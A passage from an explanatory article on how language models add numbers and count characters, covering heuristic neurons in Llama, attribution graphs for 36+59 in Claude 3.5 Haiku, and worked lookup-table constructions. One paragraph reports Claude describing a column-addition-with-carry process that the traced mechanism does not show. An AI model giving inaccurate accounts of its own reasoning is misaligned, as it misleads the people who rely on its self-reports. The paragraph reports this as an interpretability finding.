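where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it. If the patch raises the other answer from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers the original one from 0.9 to 0.45, the two fractions are 10 and 2, and $E$ is 5.

In Llama3-8B, addition needs only six attention heads and the MLP layers. One head copies the first number to the last token, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. Linear probes can recover the answer only at the last token and only from layer 16 on, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for the main calculation in the MLP layers from layer 16 on.

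They then patched individual neurons in these layers and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, for a total of 3,200 per operator. Different operators use partly different neurons. On average, 54 per cent of the neurons that matter for at least one of two operators matter for both.

To check that these neurons are enough, they replaced the activations of the other neurons in these layers, and of the heads they had left out, with averages. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit and rescaled the ratio so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully averaged model scores 0. When they kept 200 neurons per layer, the score stayed high. However, this score doesn't measure accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the model answers incorrectly even though the ratio is 0.95.

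### What the neurons respond to

For each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation against both numbers. They also applied the logit lens to the vector that the neuron writes, to see which numbers it promotes. Four addition neurons from Llama3-8B show the range of patterns:

| Layer | The neuron fires when | Numbers it promotes most |
|---:|---|---|
| 31 | the sum is between about 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
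| 31 | the tens digit of the sum is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| 17 | the numbers leave remainder 2 after division by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979 |
| 16 | the numbers are below about 100 | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

The neurons in layer 31 promote answers that match their own pattern, and Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. The neurons in layers 16 and 17 respond to properties of the inputs but don't promote any sensible set of answers. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics, because later layers often use their output. Even in the model's first MLP layer, some neurons respond to simple properties of a single number, such as ending in 8 or being greater than 100.

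To classify the neurons automatically, they defined several types of pattern. A neuron can respond to a range of values, a remainder or particular digits, either in one of the inputs or in the result. Two other types cover equal inputs, as in 40+40, and small sets of unrelated results in division.

The procedure compares two equally long lists of problems. For the label "the sum is between 150 and 180", the first list contains every problem with such a sum, and the second contains the problems on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer. If the lists overlap by at least 60 per cent, the neuron gets the label. For indirect heuristics, the problems in the second list are chosen by the neuron's activation alone. A neuron can have several labels, and 91 per cent of the important neurons got at least one.

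This figure means more for some labels than for others. An overlap of 60 per cent is far above chance for "the sum ends in 5", which fits a tenth of all problems, but "the first number is even" fits half of them, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap with it by about 50 per cent. There were also many labels to try, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each input and for the result. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types by looking at the plots, and that they set the 60 per cent threshold by judging false matches by hand.

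### The case for a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels with two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons with a given label to zero, then tested 100 problems that fit the label and 100 that do not. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. They say it did not fall further because some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their label, and because several types of neuron support each answer.

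In the second experiment, the researchers took a single problem and removed the neurons whose labels best matched it. For 36+59, the matching labels would include "the sum ends in 5" and "the first number is even". Removing these neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not match. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the labels for direct heuristics already take into account how strongly a neuron promotes the right answer. But the result shows that simple descriptions of neurons can predict which ones matter for a particular problem.

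They conclude that models add with a "bag of heuristics", which lies between memorising problems and following an algorithm. The neurons involved respond to whole classes of problems, and the same neuron helps with thousands of sums. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised individual sums should have neurons that respond to single problems.

The case against an algorithm is weaker. In the small networks trained on modular addition, each neuron also responds to a simple pattern, but together the neurons carry out a procedure that researchers can write as a formula. Removing neurons shows that the answer depends on them, but not whether they are an unordered collection or parts of one procedure.

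The model's mistakes don't settle this either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower. An algorithm running on imprecise activations could fail in the same way.

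The evidence from GPT-J needs particular care because the model got only 23 per cent of sums right with numbers up to 300. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent right on the same range. GPT-J did better with numbers below 100, where Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5 per cent accuracy.

A model could also start with one mechanism and later replace it with another. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. The experiment is good evidence against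 a mechanism that works without these neurons, but not against an algorithm that consists of them.

There is similar evidence for multiplication. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) reports that models first learn shortcuts that need only a few input tokens, then add more complex ones as training continues.

### Symbols, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic in general, they should also work when the problem isn't written as "36+59=". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, ranked the important neurons separately for each format, and kept those that appeared on all three lists.

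The lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Neurons ranked lower were more specific to one format. When the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced all others in the later layers with their averages, the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction, if the original lists had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they show only that the shared neurons are sufficient within the later MLP layers.

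Naganna and colleagues also studied calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They infer that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

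That inference goes further than the experiment supports. The copied activations come from late layers of a run that has already computed the answer, so they probably contain the answer itself. Copying them would then correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The result does show that the later layers can use the answer in the same form whether the problem is written in symbols, words or code.

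The neurons' labels varied more across formats than their importance did. For addition, 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same types of label in all three formats, and the average over the four operators was 30.6 per cent. Many of the other neurons kept some of their labels. On addition problems written in symbols, nearly four fifths of the labels described the sum, and the rest described the inputs. A full account must therefore explain how neurons come to respond to a sum that is not in the prompt.

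### Features, graphs and operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues looked for these intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons are awkward to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers worked with the features of their second network, which is called a cross-layer transcoder. At layer $\ell$, it computes

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

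Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, so a single feature can replace a signal that the model repeats over several layers. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features. The Haiku version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

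The reconstruction is far from perfect, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as "error nodes", so that the output matches the model's exactly. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and a matching output doesn't guarantee that the transcoder reaches it by the same steps as the model.

From the transcoder they build an attribution graph for one prompt. Each arrow in the graph has the strength

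$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight from it to the target. If an "ends in 6" feature has activity 3 and a weight of 0.4 to another feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's preactivation. All the incoming arrows together add up to the preactivation. The researchers then remove weak nodes and arrows, and group features with similar roles by hand.

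The arrows can add up in this way because the method keeps attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain attention itself. This omission probably matters little for short sums, since Nikankin and colleagues found that the main heads in Llama3-8B attend to the same positions in every problem.

Addition also allows an unusually complete check of what each feature does, because an operand plot can show the feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "the first number ends in 6" appears as ten parallel lines, and a feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 appears as a grid of separate dots.

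The researchers used these plots to correct several mistakes. Judging only from examples of ordinary text, they had thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They had also confused rough-size features of different precision. Features for subjects less regular than addition can't be checked this way, so their labels are less certain.

### Tracing 36+59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph for 36+59 in companion papers. At the tokens 36 and 59, some features respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. This information reaches the equals sign, where it follows parallel paths:

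| Step | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an input | "add something that ends in 9" | "add something near 57" |
| Combine both inputs | "6 plus 9" | "near 36 plus near 60" |
| Describe the sum | "ends in 5" | "near 92" |

Another path has intermediate precision. Towards the end, the paths together activate features for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

The model gets the answer by combining the two paths. The last-digit path limits the sum to numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, and the other path estimates it as 92. The closest candidate to 92 is 95, the correct sum. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the closest candidate would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten.

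The model also doesn't need a separate carry, because the rough size already includes the extra ten from 6+9. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as in ordinary column addition. They traced the answer 95 again with the longer prompt and found the same kinds of features, with no sign of column addition. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add in a different way. The graph is incomplete, so there could still be a carry somewhere else in the model.

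These results broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues. Both groups found units that respond to an input and units that respond to the result, with varying precision. The lookup-table features, which form the step between them, are new. Nikankin and colleagues had no label for a combination of two different endings, so their procedure could not have identified a neuron as responding to "6 plus 9".

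Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. They found that the features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5, so they describe a "Graph of Heuristics" rather than a bag of heuristics. They found similar but less precise features in a smaller 18-layer model, which got 98.6 per cent of the problems right, compared with 100 per cent for Haiku.

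### Why one step is not enough

It may seem wasteful to detect "6 plus 9" first, when a feature could respond directly to any sum that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single step of this kind can't produce such a feature. Suppose a unit receives separate contributions from the two numbers. Its preactivation is then

$$h(a,b)=f(a)+g(b)+c$$

where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions and $c$ is a constant. For any four numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$,

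$$h(x,y)+h(z,w)=f(x)+g(y)+f(z)+g(w)+2c=h(x,w)+h(z,y)$$

If the unit fires on $x+y$ and on $z+w$, both terms on the left are positive. The right side must then be positive too, so at least one of its terms is positive, and the unit also fires on $x+w$ or $z+y$. The same argument holds for a threshold above zero, because two values above the threshold add up to more than twice the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call this restriction the parallelogram constraint.

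If a unit fires whenever the sum ends in 5, it fires on both 36+59 and 37+58, which equal 95. But it must then also fire on 36+58=94 or 37+59=96, neither of which ends in 5. On an operand plot, these four problems are the corners of a small rectangle. A diagonal line can pass through two opposite corners and miss the other two, but the set of problems that activate the unit can't contain two opposite corners without containing at least one of the others.

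The same applies to "near 92". A unit that fires on 0+92 and on 92+0 must also fire on 0+0 or on 92+92. A single step can detect that a sum is greater than 90, because the preactivation $a+b-90$ has the required form, but it can't detect that a sum lies between two limits across the whole range of inputs.

One step is enough for a single entry in a table, however. Let $f(a)$ be 1 if $a$ ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, let $g(b)$ be 1 if $b$ ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be −1.5:

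| Problem | Preactivation | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---:|---|
| 36+59 | 0.5 | yes |
| 36+58 | −0.5 | no |
| 37+59 | −0.5 | no |
| 37+58 | −1.5 | no |

A unit in a later layer can then add the outputs of ten such entries, 0+5, 1+4, 2+3 and so on up to 9+6, and fire on every sum that ends in 5. The constraint doesn't apply to this unit, because its inputs already depend on both numbers together.

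The argument proves that the model needs an intermediate step, but not that this step has to be a table of digits. In the small modular networks that Yip and colleagues studied, neurons with wave-shaped responses performed the intermediate step. In GPT-J, too, the important neurons depend mostly on the separate inputs in earlier layers and on the sum in later ones, as we would expect from the constraint.

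The constraint also raises a question about the "6 plus 9" feature, which, according to Lindsey and colleagues, responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 in either order. A unit that sums separate contributions from the two numbers and fires on both 6+9 and 9+6 must also fire on 6+6 or 9+9. If the feature fires only on the two mixed cases, it must receive information beyond the separate inputs. That information could come from an earlier layer that has already combined the numbers, or from attention, whose patterns can differ from one problem to the next. Without it, the feature also fires on at least one pair that its label omits.

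Llama's gated neurons are not subject to the constraint at all, because they multiply two weighted sums. Suppose the first sum is 1 if $a$ ends in 6 and −1 if it ends in 9, and the second is −1 if $b$ ends in 6 and 1 if it ends in 9. Llama applies its nonlinearity, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, to the first sum only, which turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27. The neuron's activations are then:

| | $b$ ends in 6 | $b$ ends in 9 |
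|---|---:|---:|
| $a$ ends in 6 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| $a$ ends in 9 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

It is positive for exactly the two mixed cases, which a neuron without a gate can't achieve from separate inputs. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled by result in Llama could therefore combine the numbers in fewer steps. Transcoder features have no gates, so a transcoder trained on a gated model might need lookup-table features even where the model has nothing similar. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's neurons as applying a nonlinearity to a sum. If so, the constraint applies to the model as well as to the transcoder.

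### Changing one path at a time

The graph describes the transcoder, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of each feature group's activity and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing features had the effects expected if the two paths are separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either input weakened "6 plus 9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95", but left "near 92" mostly unchanged. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rough table and "near 92", but did not affect the last-digit path.

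The answers were less predictable. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had replaced the 6 with a second 9 and added 9+9 to get a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 6+6=12 and therefore 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. Both answers stayed in the nineties, which supports the claim that the model can still get the tens digit right when the last-digit path is disrupted. But the account doesn't explain why the new last digits were 8 and 1. The intervention may be partly responsible, because it gives features negative activity, which never happens in a normal run.

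Directly suppressing the "6 plus 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing "ends in 95" spread them more widely. This fits the idea that the lookup table makes the answer precise while another path supplies its approximate size.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed, because the researchers keep attention fixed and hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, suppressing "ends in 6" must weaken "6 plus 9" by the amount the arrow between them indicates. The effects in later layers, especially on the answer, are the real tests of the graph. These tests are coarse, since the researchers usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the intervention has the greatest effect.

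### The same table in other contexts

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 plus 9" feature was active in academic citations, which contain no written sum. One was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number. To predict the year, the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The graph for this citation contained five features that the researchers recognised from plain addition, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" features with features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the answers of 98 and 91, because the researchers could predict the last digit of 8 from the table entry for 9+9, and the rest of the year stayed the same.

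The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations. Each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and one started at minute 6, so the model had to predict an end at minute 45. These cases were selected, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples therefore show that Haiku can reuse a table entry, but not how often it does.

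A reusable table creates a further problem when the sum is only part of a calculation. In (4+5)×3, the model needs the 9 but shouldn't output it. The graph for this problem suggests that the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9 by default. Other features respond to the type of expression, and when these are active, the 4+5 features also drive later steps that lead to 27. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how the model recognises that a citation or a table of observations calls for addition.

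## How a lookup table can be built from circular number codes

A model that stores numbers on circles can add with a lookup table, because a single neuron can compute the table's entry for 6 plus 9 from the circular codes of the two numbers. The worked example below does not come from a published paper. It uses the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, three of the four that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted in GPT-J.

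### Why adding the codes is not enough

Suppose attention copies the codes of two numbers, a = 36 and b = 59, to the last token, where they are added together in the residual stream. Any weighted sum of the entries there has the form f(a) + g(b), but the cosine of the angle that represents a + b can't be written in this form.

A weighted sum, which here has the form $f(a)+g(b)+c$, can't even approximate $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/10)$. For any fixed $a$, the cosine averages to zero over the ten possible last digits of $b$, because ten evenly spaced points on a circle cancel out. The same is true for any fixed $b$. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the best approximation of this form is therefore the constant zero, which explains none of the variation.

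The parallelogram constraint follows from the same property, so both accounts of addition need a nonlinear step between the inputs and the sum.

### A detector for one last digit

Let $d$ be the distance between a number and the digit that a neuron should detect. The detector adds one cosine for each of the three circles:

$$f(d)=\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{5}+\cos(\pi d)$$

It repeats every ten numbers, so these are all its values for whole numbers:

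| Distance | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | $f(d)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 7 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −2.12 |
| 4 or 6 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The detector outputs 3 for the right digit and at most 0.5 for any other. The circle with period 10 alone separates neighbouring digits less well, because its cosine only falls from 1 to 0.81 when the digit is off by 1.

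A neuron can compute $f(a-6)$ as a weighted sum of the entries in the code of $a$. For period 10,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10}=\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot6}{10}\cos\frac{2\pi a}{10}+\sin\frac{2\pi\cdot6}{10}\sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}$$

The cosine and sine of 6 are constants, −0.81 and −0.59, so the neuron can store them as weights. It does the same for the other two circles. Its weights are therefore the code of 6 on the three circles, and $f(a-6)$ measures how well the code of $a$ matches it. The number 36 has the same position as 6 on all three circles, so $f(36-6)$ equals the maximum, 3.

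### One entry in the table

A neuron for "6 plus 9" adds two detectors and subtracts a threshold of 4:

$$n_{6,9}(a,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(f(a-6)+f(b-9)-4\big)$$

| Problem | $f(a-6)$ | $f(b-9)$ | Total | Neuron's output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 36+59 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 36+58 | 3 | 0.12 | 3.12 | 0 |
| 36+57 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 37+58 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 39+56 | −2.12 | −2.12 | −4.24 | 0 |

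Over all 100 pairs of last digits, the total reaches 6 only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Every other pair totals 3.5 or less. The neuron doesn't fire on 37+58, although the answer is also 95, so the table needs another entry for 7 and 8. It also needs one for 9 and 6, the same digits in reverse order. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to both orders, so it would have to combine two entries of this kind.

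The three circles also make the entry resistant to noise. With a threshold of 4.75, halfway between 3.5 and 6, the total could be off by almost 1.25 without changing whether the neuron fires. With only the circle of period 10, the right pair would score 2 and the next best pair 1.81, so an error of 0.1 could cause a mistake.

Apart from its constant threshold, this neuron is a special case of the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to preactivations in GPT-J. In this case, the strengths at periods 2, 5 and 10 are 1, the peak for a is 6, the peak for b is 9, and everything else is zero. A good fit to their formula is therefore compatible with a lookup table. The fitted values would be more informative than the quality of the fit, because a table entry needs several periods that peak at the same digit, while a neuron with one dominant period responds more broadly.

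### From the table to the code of the sum

A complete table has 100 neurons, one for each pair of last digits $i$ and $j$:

$$n_{ij}(a,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(f(a-i)+f(b-j)-4\big)$$

For every problem, exactly one neuron fires, with an activation of 2. Let each neuron write half of its answer's point to the circle with period 10:

$$\tfrac12\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{10}\right)$$

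The layer's output is then

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{10}\right)$$

The Clock algorithm predicts exactly this code. For 36+59, only the neuron for the units digits 6 and 9 fires. Its answer, 15, lies at 180 degrees on the period-10 circle, the same position as 95. The same neurons could write the correct points to the circles with periods 5 and 2. One MLP layer of GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, so the table would take up about 0.6 per cent of it.

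An experimenter could accurately describe this layer in two ways, depending on which part they examined. They would find the angle of the sum in its output, where they could patch it successfully, and a memorised table of digits in its neurons.

### The same code without a table

Other neurons can produce the same output. Keep only the circle with period 10 and remove the threshold:

$$m_{ij}(a,b)=\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a-i)}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi(b-j)}{10}\right)$$

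These neurons are broadly tuned, so 41 of the 100 fire for any given problem. If each one writes to the angle of $i+j$ as before, their total points exactly to the sum's position on the circle, and scaling down the output weights gives the same vector as the table.

The total points to the correct answer because of symmetry. If a increases by 1, the pattern of activity shifts by one neuron, and the newly active neurons' contributions point 36 degrees further round the circle, so the total turns by 36 degrees. The same is true for b. For 0+0, the contributions on either side of zero degrees balance, so the total points to zero. It therefore points to the correct answer for every other pair of whole numbers too. The argument works for many thresholds and response shapes, but fails without a nonlinearity because the contributions then cancel completely.

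Multiplying the two codes directly, as in the original Clock algorithm, takes just four products.

| Method | Units | Units active on 36+59 | Angle of the output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup table | 100 | 1 | 180° |
| Broadly tuned neurons | 100 | 41 | 180° |
| Multiplication | 4 | 4 | 180° |

Finding the code of the sum in a model therefore doesn't reveal which of these methods produced it.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that broad tuning also works without evenly spaced neurons. It considers addition modulo an odd prime. Each unit adds one cosine of a and one of b, with a random phase for each, and applies a ReLU. Its output weights are a cosine whose phase is the sum of the other two. As the number of units grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. Averaged over the random phases, one unit's contribution to a possible answer $c$ is

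$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\frac{2\pi w(c-a-b)}{P}$$

where $P$ is the modulus and $w$ the unit's frequency. This is highest at the right answer. The principle is the same as in the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in small networks.

Broadly tuned neurons can also look as if they follow rules. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron with a single frequency fires on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. In the example above, the neuron for 6 and 9 favours answers whose last digit is near 5 when the inputs' last digits are near 6 and 9 on the circle. Raising the threshold makes this loose rule narrower, so there is no sharp boundary between a wave and a table entry.

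The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B fits broad tuning better than a pure lookup table, because each of the 28 addition neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified has an activation pattern that repeats with a single period. A table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 would fire only on sums ending in 5, which recur every ten numbers, so a neuron with period 2 or 5 can't be a single entry. The plots are weaker evidence against table entries for neurons with period 10, because they average each neuron's activation over all problems with the same sum. A neuron that fired only for numbers ending in 6 and 9 would also show a regular peak at sums ending in 5.

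The methods give different results between whole numbers. Suppose an experimenter gradually moves the code of 36 towards the code of 37, turning each circle by the same fraction of its step. Multiplication turns the sum's angle steadily from 180 to 216 degrees. The table with a threshold of 4 keeps the angle at 180 degrees for roughly the first third of the move, then turns it to 216 degrees during the middle third. An experimenter could therefore use intermediate codes to distinguish methods that agree on every whole-number problem.

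### Using size to settle on 95

The table provides only the last digit, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the sum. If the estimate narrows the sum to fewer than ten consecutive numbers, at most one of them has the right last digit. For example, if the sum is between 88 and 96 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

The estimate can come from the line in the helix. This takes no lookup table, because adding the positions of 36 and 59 on the line gives the position of 95.

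A simple score for each possible answer $c$ shows how the two signals combine. Suppose the estimate is 92:

$$S(c)=f(c-95)-0.1\,(c-92)^2$$

| Answer | Last-digit score | Size score | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 85 | 3 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 91 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 92 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 94 | 0.12 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| 95 | 3 | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| 105 | 3 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The answer 95 has the highest total score, although 92 has the best size score. An ordinary output layer could compute both parts of the score. For the last digit, it compares the code of the sum with the stored code of each answer, as in the Clock algorithm. For an answer $c$ and an estimate $s$, the size score expands to $0.2cs-0.1c^2-0.1s^2$. The last term doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every answer. For each answer, the layer therefore only needs to multiply $s$ by the fixed weight $0.2c$ and add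 the constant $-0.1c^2$.

The example proves that circular codes, a lookup table and a rough-size path are compatible, but not that GPT-J or Haiku contains these neurons. The number 0.1, the thresholds and the equal strengths of the circles are convenient choices, and a trained model could use different values.

### How the lookup-table study relates the two accounts

Ameisen and colleagues also consider the accounts compatible, though they do not derive one from the other. They summarise the Clock algorithm as a separate calculation for each period, with results that reinforce one another at the right answer. In their view, the features in Haiku are essentially "high- and low-precision versions of that method". The "6 plus 9" feature belongs to the high-precision version and the "near 92" feature to the low-precision version.

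They also note that some of their important features have operand plots similar to those of the GPT-J neurons, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with sums of waves. The table entry derived above is a sum of waves with a threshold, so we would expect this similarity if the features read circular codes.

But Ameisen and colleagues found other important features that they say Fourier terms can't describe, such as features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95. Numbers that begin with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on) don't recur at a fixed interval. The researchers take these features as a sign that the fitted helix leaves something out. They also found a feature that promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

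The objection is weaker for numbers below 100, because a threshold on a single wave with period 100 can pick out the nineties. If the wave peaks at 94.5, its value is 0.960 at 90 and 99 but 0.941 at 89 and 0, so a threshold of 0.95 separates them. But the margin is only about 0.01 on each side, and a little noise would move the boundary. Computing the tens digit reliably would probably take more than this one circle.

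Ameisen and colleagues say that some of the less important, roughly periodic features could be artefacts of the periodic number code. A similar problem could affect even a clear lookup table, as the two sets of 100 neurons suggest. They produce the same output, but one has a single active neuron and the other has 41. Because a cross-layer transcoder is trained with a penalty on active features, it would tend to learn the table even if the model's own neurons were broadly tuned.

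Changing the transcoder's features and measuring the effect on the model wouldn't necessarily show whether a feature's output comes from one neuron or many. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature changes the last digit of the sum from 5 to 8, and later layers would receive the same change in either case. The lookup-table feature can therefore correctly describe what an MLP layer contributes without describing its neurons.

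### Counting characters: one mechanism described both ways

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a different task, in which Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. It describes the mechanism both as features and as geometry. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface, and here it lies in activation space. Several of the researchers had earlier traced 36+59.

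For this task, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the line width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. The text doesn't give these quantities, and tokens don't come with character counts. In the main example, the lines wrap at 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

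To test Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts. The ranges are wider for higher counts. They compare these features with place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

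They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions capture 95 per cent of the variation among these averages, which form a curve resembling a helix in the space of those directions. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the directions of individual features. The features therefore divide the curve into overlapping sections, and their relative strengths give the position within a section.

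A straight line also predicts the count well, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variation, but the researchers argue that a line would be a poor code. Fitting 150 counts on a line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts. Giving every count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing very long vectors or so many dimensions.

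This compromise has a side effect called ringing, in which the similarity of two counts' codes falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises again. The last-digit detector does the same, falling to −2.12 at a distance of 3 and rising to 0.5 at 4. In both cases, the few waves that form the narrow peak can't cancel out perfectly everywhere else. Waves describe the character counts almost as well as the best possible directions do, explaining at most 10 per cent less of the variation.

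Two interventions support the claim that Haiku uses this curve. When the researchers deleted the curve's directions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the code for 42 characters with the average code for a different count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

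### How attention compares two counts

Some attention heads compare the current count with the line width to find out how much room is left. An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from the earlier one. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it can depend on two numbers jointly, which a weighted sum of their codes can't.

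A simplified version with one circle shows how this works. Let $i$ be the current count, $k$ the line width and $w$ the circle's frequency. If the head first turns the code of $i$ forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the dot product is

$$\cos(w(i+\varepsilon))\cos(wk)+\sin(w(i+\varepsilon))\sin(wk)=\cos(w(k-i-\varepsilon))$$

The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The calculation uses the same kind of identity as the Clock algorithm, but to subtract instead of add.

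Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights align each count with a slightly larger line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer didn't do this. When the count approaches the width, these heads attend strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the line is nearly full. The same weights work for any line width, without a separate rule for each one.

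A single head isn't precise enough, and one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Sets of about three heads with different offsets solve this, because each head's output changes most over a different range. Together their outputs form a curve in two dimensions on which all the values are well separated. As with the count, deleting or replacing this two-dimensional code affected how the model predicted line breaks.

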